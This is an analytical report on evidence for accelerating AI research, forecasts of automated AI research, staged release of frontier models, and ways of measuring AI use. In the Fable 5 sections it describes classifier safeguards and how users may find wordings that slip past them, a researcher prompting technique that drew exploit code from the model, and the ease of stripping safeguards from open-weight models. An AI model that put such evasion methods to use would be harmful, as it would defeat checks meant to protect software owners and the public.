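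By November, Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already met it. The test in the July version of Anthropic's policy is whether overall progress is twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. METR's central estimate roughly meets that test, but it would fall short of one that required AI alone to double the pace, because the figure is about 1.7 when only AI's share is counted.

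### Why unreleased models change the result

The series METR used includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone support a weaker conclusion. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) With only those models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to defend.

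Only results from later models can show whether progress jumped once or sped up. If the best model's score had been rising by 15 points a year, it should rise another 7.5 points in the six months after a single jump, or 15 points if the rate has doubled. Internal models provide these later results months before the public gets them.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to learn to use it, the ratio is 1.69. These fits suggest an acceleration smaller than METR's, though their error bars are wide and METR saw evidence that dprkay did not. A jump could come from a one-off move to a larger model. METR's statement that training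 compute did not cause the acceleration seems to count against this, but dprkay wonders whether it covers only the later slope.

Internal models are also harder to place on a chart. Two of the unreleased models in METR's series have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The unreleased models may be other versions of the public ones. An index can also understate an internal model's strengths. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model called Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many of the general skills that raise a model's score on the index.

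Changes in release policy can distort the public series too. If a developer cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from four months to one over a year, that year's releases will contain 15 months of progress. The public trend will then look 25% faster although the research has not sped up. If the developer starts to hold models back, the public trend will look too slow.

### One speed-up or two

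nostalgebraist, a blogger, proposed another explanation after METR's report came out. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, splits the public ECI record by company. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such change that year. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025 and was about as large, roughly a doubling. So each company has sped up once, and the frontier has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace.

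OpenAI's acceleration coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited it to AI assistants, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic may have had the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. This would explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. But METR has seen the internal data and still thinks AI is the main reason for the current pace, which this explanation doesn't account for.

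Combined figures for several companies can also accelerate without any one company speeding up. Todd describes this effect in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using the companies' revenue, which some forecasters treat as another measure of progress. Combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth would have risen towards Anthropic's rate even if neither company had sped up. Likewise, the frontier on a capability index becomes steeper when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower-improving one.

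### From the index to a time horizon

Forecasters often convert an index score into METR's time horizon. In its simplest form, the conversion is:

horizon = H₀ × 2^((ECI − E₀)/k)

H₀ and E₀ are the horizon and ECI of a reference model, and k is the number of index points per doubling of the horizon, which was about five when Epoch launched the index. With GPT-5 as the reference (an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's version 1.1 tasks), GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 to 169 converts to a horizon of 33 to 50 hours. On METR's newer tasks, its measured horizon is about a working week, so the conversion worked well in this case.

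The result is very sensitive to k, however, because any error grows with each doubling. For Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, the same formula gives:

| Points per doubling (k) | Doublings since GPT-5 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 228 hours |
| 5 | 4.8 | 99 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 57 hours |

A forecaster can therefore put the same model at one and a half working weeks or nearly six.

Even an accurate conversion would give a horizon only for METR-style tasks. Naam compared such horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. He also applied the conversion to the best model available on 1 September and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes on the companies' own work. These ratios are about four times those he found when he compared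 horizons for the same models, so much of the difference comes from using a stronger model. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR-style trend predicts.

Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its internal work. He considers the objection that Anthropic might be well ahead of the other two companies. METR's assessment and Naam's comparison cover different companies and different kinds of work, so neither refutes the other.

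### How forecasts moved during 2026

Cotra published predictions for 2026 in January and had to raise them early in the year, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The AI Futures Project, known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts at about the same time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

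Some of this change came from new data. METR had switched to version 1.1, and Kokotajlo now expected the time horizon to double every four months instead of every five and a half. The rest came from Kokotajlo's judgment. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That revision alone brings the date forward by roughly six months, because a threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings of four months each.

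By August the group was less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They came to prefer forecasting from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the excess over 1 keeps doubling, so that an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to the event they want to predict, but estimating it depends on reports of how much AI helps, which METR found hard to trust.

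METR's assessment led to a much larger revision on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, previously gave even odds of it happening before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November report by the news outlet Nextgov/FCW.

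Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario could be too optimistic about benchmarks in general and too cautious about AI's effect on research.

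The November forecasts from Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project do not independently confirm one another, because all three responded to the same report, and its most important evidence was hidden from the public. Mowshowitz was less surprised than the others because Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

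Forecasters also disagree about how long a faster pace can last. Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound as better models make researchers faster still, and that a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. dprkay identifies the cost of running the models as another constraint. By mid-August, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used the most tokens were using at least $7,500 worth a day, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, such spending can double only a few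 more times.

### The case for slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They want to take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects, and they chart views of AI by how seriously each view takes these two things. Many AI company leaders score high on the first and low on the second, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years.

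This argument can hold even if METR is right. A company could double its progress on well-specified tasks while hospitals, courts and factories adopted the results no faster than before. The disagreement is sharper over AI research, which happens inside a few companies that can reorganise quickly and are keen to use their own models. AI can relieve part of the problem if the main limits on research are computing power and a supply of ideas, but if they are judgment and slow experiments, gains on tasks with checkable answers may help much less than the index suggests. Anthropic's rising uplift estimates support the first possibility, while METR's low marks for models' evaluation designs and Naam's figures from OpenAI support the second.

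More detailed records from inside the companies would help to decide between them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to gather evidence on self-improvement and its bottlenecks. They prefer to respond to the uncertainty by making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### When a capability exists and when people can use it

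The AI Futures Project's two milestones concern what an AI company would do with its own staff, so a company could reach either one with a model that no customer had ever used. A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 therefore does not imply that anyone outside the company will have access to it that year.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a Claude model above the Opus line until Fable 5 came out 15 weeks later. A forecast of when Anthropic would have such a model and a forecast of when the public would get one could therefore both have been right despite being more than three months apart.

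Faster progress widens this gap even if the delay stays the same. In 15 weeks a developer gains about 4.5 AECI points at the old rate of 15.5 a year, and more than eight at the recent rate of about 29. People who can judge only by public models will then be further behind what companies have. Forecasters of public access must also predict safety decisions, prices and government orders, which they can't do by extrapolating test scores.

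## How developers open a model to more people in stages

A flagship rarely has a single release date, because developers open it in stages:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Claude Mythos Preview, from 24 February |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer chooses | Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April |
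| Trusted access | Users who apply and pass the developer's checks | Claude Mythos 5.1, from October |
| General availability | Any customer in supported countries | GPT-5.6 Sol, from 9 July |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | None of the models discussed below |

A model can skip a stage, stop partway or go back. Mythos Preview never reached general availability, and Fable 5 lost it for 19 days.

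A developer may also offer trusted access to a model other than its flagship. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the Fairwind Program, which gives approved cloud customers, government agencies and security companies a specialised model called Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. That model belongs to Google's lighter Flash line, so a tracker cannot judge how capable the defenders' model is from the label "trusted access" alone.

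### What else a developer can widen or narrow

Two customers at the same stage can have very different access. Price is the most visible difference. At list prices, a job that reads ten million tokens and writes two million would have cost $500 on Mythos Preview, $200 on Fable 5 and $160 on Fable 5.2. The same job would cost $110 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $40 on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in credits for the first users of Mythos Preview, so many of them did not pay the list price at first.

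Usage limits matter more to subscribers. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, most paid plans let customers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After a week, subscribers had to buy credits to use it at all.

Data retention rules can exclude customers who can afford a model. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, even when a business uses them through another company's cloud. It uses the records to detect attacks that run across many requests, and it promised not to train models on them. A business that cannot let a supplier store its data would have to use a weaker model, even though Fable 5 is generally available.

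Developers can also give more people access to a single function of a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that checks a customer's code for flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, the product was then in public beta for enterprise customers. These customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code without belonging to the small group that could use the model directly.

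### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Mythos family went through more changes of access in 2026 than any other flagship described here. These are the main dates, from the company's own announcements:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Limited release of Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations gained it |
| 2 June | Expansion of Project Glasswing | About 150 more could join after security checks |
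| 9 June | Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gained Fable 5; Glasswing partners gained Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Suspension of both models | Everyone lost access |
| 26 June | Partial return of Mythos 5 | Some US organisations regained it |
| 1 July | Return of Fable 5 | The public regained it |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers gained code scans |
| 6 October | Three tiers of verified access | Security professionals could apply |
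| 9 November | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public gained Fable 5.2; approved organisations gained Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 in a US government cloud | Verified public-sector security teams gained it |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview as a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it had developed strong enough safeguards and tried them on a less dangerous Opus model.

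In June, Project Glasswing added power, water and healthcare organisations, among others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at about 50 and the new one at about 150, in more than 15 countries. A week later, Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) gave the total as about 200 organisations, including the US government, while Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported more than 200 companies and governments.

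These totals match Anthropic's figures only if all the new organisations had already joined. Anthropic had said that each would first have to meet its security requirements, but did not say how many had. The number with working access on 9 June may therefore have been well below 200. A count of organisations is also a poor measure of how many people had access, since a bank with thousands of engineers counts the same as a small non-profit.

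### One model under two names

Anthropic makes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of the same model by turning particular safeguards on or off:

| Version | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | The public |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Off | On | Glasswing partners |
| Mythos 5 for biology | On | Off | Selected researchers |

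Anthropic refers to the biology version sometimes as Fable 5 with safeguards removed and sometimes as Mythos 5, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which restrictions a user faces.

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers pass the requests they block to Opus 4.8. They block dangerous requests, such as building a chain of working exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws in a program, which could come from the program's owner or an attacker. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". With this margin, if a user finds a wording that slips past the classifiers, the request is more likely to be harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that it would turn away more legitimate work.

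The biology safeguards are broader still. Anthropic used to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was that models of this class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Fable 5 therefore redirected most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

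Because of this design, a tracker cannot assign a single level of public capability to 9 June. On that date the public gained nearly everything that Mythos 5 could do in general programming or financial analysis, but in cybersecurity it still had roughly what Opus 4.8 had offered since 28 May.

### Fable 5 goes offline and comes back

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either new model, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older Claude models stayed available.

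Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

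Anthropic obviously wanted its product back, but it was not alone in its view of the risk. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. The government's reasons are harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern.

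Mythos 5 became available again first, on 26 June, but only to some US organisations and with the government's approval. Foreign partners had to wait. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

The service reopened with the same model and a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A retest on general knowledge should have given the same score as before, but the extra flags might have changed the score on debugging.

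### From chosen partners to applicants

In October Anthropic replaced most invitations with applications to an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. Security teams apply for whichever of its three tiers suits their work. Higher access means fewer blocked requests, on cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as on Mythos. Existing Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. After this change, the number of Glasswing members no longer measured defenders' access to Mythos.

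With the 5.2 models in November, Anthropic offered a similar application process to organisations in biomedical research. It then expanded where customers could run Mythos. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that approved security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government work. It was the first hosting region where customers could use Mythos on data covered by US arms-export rules. Some of these teams might have qualified for Mythos earlier but had no permitted place to run it.

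### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI took a shorter route with GPT-5.6 Sol, opening a limited preview on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI, 2026). The preview had roughly 20 approved customers, whom OpenAI had not named, according to O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. DeepLearning.AI's article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that some of these customers could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

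Public access followed on 9 July. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) said that the model might take 24 hours to reach everyone. Unlike Mythos Preview, the model that OpenAI previewed was itself then released to the public.

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but did not release it to the public. A small group of testers worked with it on cyber defence. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, would get access next, but that the company gave no date beyond "soon".

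The wait lasted 13 days, as long as Sol's. On 13 October, Google opened the model to subscribers on the cheaper AI Pro plan as well as Ultra (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Developers could use it through the paid version of Google's API (Oberoi, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, 2026). Google's announcement lists "consumers" among those gaining access (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), but people on the free plan were still waiting. Argon was generally available in the sense that any customer could buy access, but 13 October is too early to count as the date when most Gemini users could use it.

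### US government review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a framework for reviewing the most advanced models. If a developer volunteers, federal agencies may examine its model's national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Officials were still working out the framework when OpenAI began its preview more than three weeks later.

Government action took two other forms in June. OpenAI limited its preview at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended its models after release under a binding order. That order came even though the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

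Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the OpenAI preview. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That describes a veto over each customer. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could also mean it simply sent officials a list.

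OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest way to a wider release, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" and that it wanted a repeatable process for later models. It argued that government control over access keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected to how officials were choosing companies one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight."

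The delay was only thirteen days, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to dislike any delay. But Trahan's objection does not depend on the delay's length, because a company left out of the preview had no published rule to consult and no obvious way to appeal.

Anthropic does not oppose giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases decisions on technical facts. After the suspension, it promised officials earlier access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and staff to help with the tests. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A finding that weaker models can reproduce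 would score low on the first measure, giving officials a stated reason to leave the model online.

### Which date belongs on the chart

Fable 5 reached general release 63 days after the limited release of Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from limited to general release in 13 days. These gaps measure different things, because Sol's is the time one model spent in preview, whereas Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models. Mythos Preview has no general release date, and Fable 5 became public on the same day that partners received Mythos 5.

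By the 7 April announcement, many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, so outside use probably began in March.

Changing a model's date changes how far it appears above or below a trend line, by the line's slope multiplied by the difference between the dates. On the Epoch index, where recent progress has averaged 14 points a year, a 13-day difference moves a model by half a point and a 63-day difference moves it by 2.4 points. Nobody would notice the half point on a chart, because Sol's margin of error is almost six points wide.

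The effect is much larger when analysts use a few recent models to test for a speed-up. In Anthropic's steepest estimate from April, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year after Opus 4.6, which had come out 61 days before Mythos Preview. Keeping the same gain in score but changing the date of the newer model gives:

| Date for Mythos-level capability | Days after Opus 4.6 | Slope after the break, per year | Ratio to the earlier slope |
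|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 19 | 216 | 13.8 |
| 7 April, limited release | 61 | 67 | 4.3 |
| 9 June, general release of Fable 5 | 124 | 33 | 2.1 |

The last row counts Fable 5 as equal to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic says the newer model is comparable or somewhat stronger. The first row is the least fair comparison because it uses one model's internal date and another's public date. If Opus 4.6 had also spent six weeks in internal use before its release, comparing internal dates would bring the ratio back to 4.3. Analysts should therefore date every model at the same stage. If the delay between stages is constant, using the later stage moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope.

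But release delays change over time. If a developer went from releasing models immediately to waiting the full 30 days for a government review, its public capability trend would look about 8% slower for a year.

The best stage to use for dating a model depends on the question. Internal dates are best for judging the pace of research, but developers seldom publish them. The date of limited release marks when selected outsiders could start using a capability, and general availability marks when ordinary customers could. A chart of public access also has to allow for withdrawals, which most charts of the frontier don't show because they plot the best score so far. For 19 days in June, the best model available to the public on the Epoch index was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, down from Fable 5, at 162.5. The drop was tiny because a rival's model was almost as good. The loss was probably greater for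 Anthropic's customers, who had to go back to Opus 4.8.

### What an access record should contain

A single "release date" column cannot hold this history. A better record would have a new entry each time a developer changes who can use a model or on what terms, and each entry would have a start date and an end date. The entry for Fable 5's return might look like this:

| Field | Fable 5 from 1 July 2026 |
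|---|---|
| Underlying model | Same as Mythos 5 |
| Stage | General availability, restored |
| Earlier period at this stage | 9 to 12 June |
| Places and platforms | Worldwide on Anthropic's own services; other companies' clouds to follow |
| Restricted functions | Most biology and chemistry; much of cybersecurity |
| Safeguards | New cybersecurity classifier, stricter than in June |
| Price | $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens |
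| Subscriber limits | Up to 50% of weekly allowance until 7 July, then credits |
| Data retention | 30 days |
| Reason for the change | US government lifted export controls on 30 June |
| Evidence | Anthropic's notice of 30 June, updated on 1 July |

Entries for limited releases also need a count of users and a note on what it covers. "About 200 organisations" could mean organisations that a developer has invited, approved or seen using the model. The record should list the announcement date and the date access began separately, and leave one blank if the developer has given only the other. For Mythos Preview, the start of partner access would be blank because it is given only as "several weeks" before 7 April.

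## How the spread of use is measured

An access record lists who may use a model, but not how many of them do, or how much. Use can grow in breadth (how many people use AI), intensity (how much each of them uses it), and delegation (how much work a model does without a person checking). Suppose 50 of a company's 100 programmers each ask a chatbot ten questions a day. If the other 50 start doing the same, breadth doubles. If the first 50 ask 20 questions each instead, intensity and total use double, but breadth stays the same. If those 50 set agents running overnight and accept the code without reading it, delegation rises sharply, even though they may type fewer requests.

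### Counting users

User counts measure how many people use the models, and most of them come from the developers. In early December 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. In February it had reported 900 million weekly users, with more than 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If the December figure includes both personal and business customers, the paying share rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%. Subscribers get larger usage allowances, so the rise is also a rough sign of heavier use.

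The counts between those dates are harder to reconcile. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported on 30 July that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025. A day later OpenAI claimed more than a billion "active users", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). On 2 November an OpenAI executive put the number at 1.2 billion weekly users, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported a gain of 200 million in two months. If all these figures are weekly, the count barely moved in August and then rose by a fifth by early November. Rounding or a change of definition could also produce that pattern. The rise began at about the time GPT-6 Astra came out, but the count doesn't measure whether the new users came for Astra or ever used it.

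Comparisons between companies depend on the counting period. Someone who opens an app once a month always appears in its monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. Comparisons also depend on the starting date. BNN Bloomberg reports that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts the figure at eight and a half. Facebook opened to the general public more than two years after its launch at Harvard, which probably explains the difference.

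### Which model, and with which safeguards

A person who used ChatGPT last week may have used any of several models, which differ widely in capability. In Epoch AI's September ECI figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scores 143.6. The best models had passed that last score by March 2025. The 18-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Instant equals about 15 months of progress at the recent rate.

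Usage totals are also hard to interpret because they combine people on different plans. A total for the Gemini app in late October would have included both subscribers, who had Gemini 4 Argon, and free users, who did not. Working out how many people used a flagship at full strength would also require data on effort settings, usage limits and automatic switches between models.

User counts are even less informative about safeguards. A customer whose blocked request went to Opus 4.8 still counts as a Fable 5 user, and a security team that reaches Mythos 5 only through Claude Security would appear in that product's figures. The problem is worse for open-weight models. People who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, as CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, notes in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Download counts don't show how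 many have done so.

### Tokens and revenue

Token counts come closer to measuring intensity of use. In June, Bogaart and colleagues summarised an estimate by Epoch's Emberson and Sevilla that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Token totals need careful interpretation, though, because agents reread the same text many times. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 talk, an agent may take 20 to 100 turns on one task.

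A 25-fold rise in tokens can reflect a switch from single questions to agents, with far less than 25 times as much work done. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens to a record that the model rereads in full each turn. The final record contains only 100,000 tokens, but the model processes 2.55 million input tokens. A developer can store the results of earlier reading and charge much less to reuse them. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's list prices of $1.74 per million new tokens and $0.0145 per million stored ones, this input costs about 21 cents, compared with $4.44 without the stored results.

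Revenue is harder to inflate, particularly in a securities filing, where false statements carry legal penalties. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from the company's filing. If the average price of a token had halved over that year, the number of tokens sold would have risen 24-fold. Revenue excludes use by free users, Anthropic's own staff and people who run open-weight models on their own computers. It also doesn't show whether the money came from many small customers or a few large ones.

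### Surveys and acknowledgements

Surveys reach people whatever product they use, and the people who run them don't sell AI. Fortune reported in December that, according to a Census Bureau survey, a quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. In Gallup's third-quarter poll, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said daily.

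The Census and Gallup figures are compatible because the Census counts businesses and Gallup counts people. If one business with 91 employees uses AI and nine businesses with one employee each don't, only 10% of the businesses use AI, but 91% of the employees work at one that does. Staff may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing. Gallup measures both how many workers use AI and how often they use it, and only about three in ten of those who use it do so every day. Neither survey shows which model people used, and some people will have used AI inside other software without noticing.

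Acknowledgements in research papers are a narrower source, but they record use in a finished piece of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged a language model. Part of the rise in mathematics may come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI. The 6% figure is still more interesting because it concerns what the AI did, not just whether it was used.

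### What developers publish about their own use

Developers hold records that could answer most of these questions, but publish only parts of them. OpenAI has released data on its researchers' use of coding agents. In October, Epoch AI estimated that this use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. The researchers are among the heaviest users anywhere and don't pay their own bills, so their habits are a poor guide to those of ordinary programmers, though they may better indicate what programmers would do if agents were much cheaper.

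Spending of this kind measures how intensively people use AI, but it is only weak evidence of how much they delegate to it. A researcher who runs ten agents at once can hardly read everything they produce, but might check each result closely before using it. A direct measure of delegation would record how many steps an agent takes between human approvals, and what share of its output someone reviews before it takes effect. METR's time horizons can't substitute for this measure, because they show how long a task a model could finish, whether or not anyone trusts it to work alone.

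### Capacity to run agents

Epoch also estimates how much agent work the world's chips could support, by combining chip sales data with an index of how fast each type of chip runs such work. By its count, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

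Agents gain more from new chips than faster arithmetic alone would explain, because their speed depends heavily on memory. As an agent's record grows, the system must keep the stored results of earlier reading ready to use and move them quickly between chips. SemiAnalysis describes these demands as the main difference from older speed tests, which sent a model one request of fixed length. A chip with more memory and faster connections can therefore run many more agents even if its arithmetic is only a little faster.

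Computing capacity limits use. Capacity that grows 4.6 times a year doubles about every five and a half months. If OpenAI's researchers had kept doubling their use every month for that long, it would have risen more than 40-fold, so they would have taken a rapidly growing share of OpenAI's capacity. The world total is also a poor measure of flagship use, since Epoch AI argues that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The leading developers also use some of theirs for training and experiments. In September, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how five large developers divide their computing power between research, training and serving users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

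### How long before anyone can download it

People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer counts their use. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who run GLM-5.2 on internal clusters because it is faster there than through public services. Since trackers can't measure this use well, they instead measure how long it takes for a given level of capability to become available to download.

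The simplest method is to find the first closed model that reached an open model's ECI score and count the days between the two releases. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. The first closed model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March, so the lag is 133 days.

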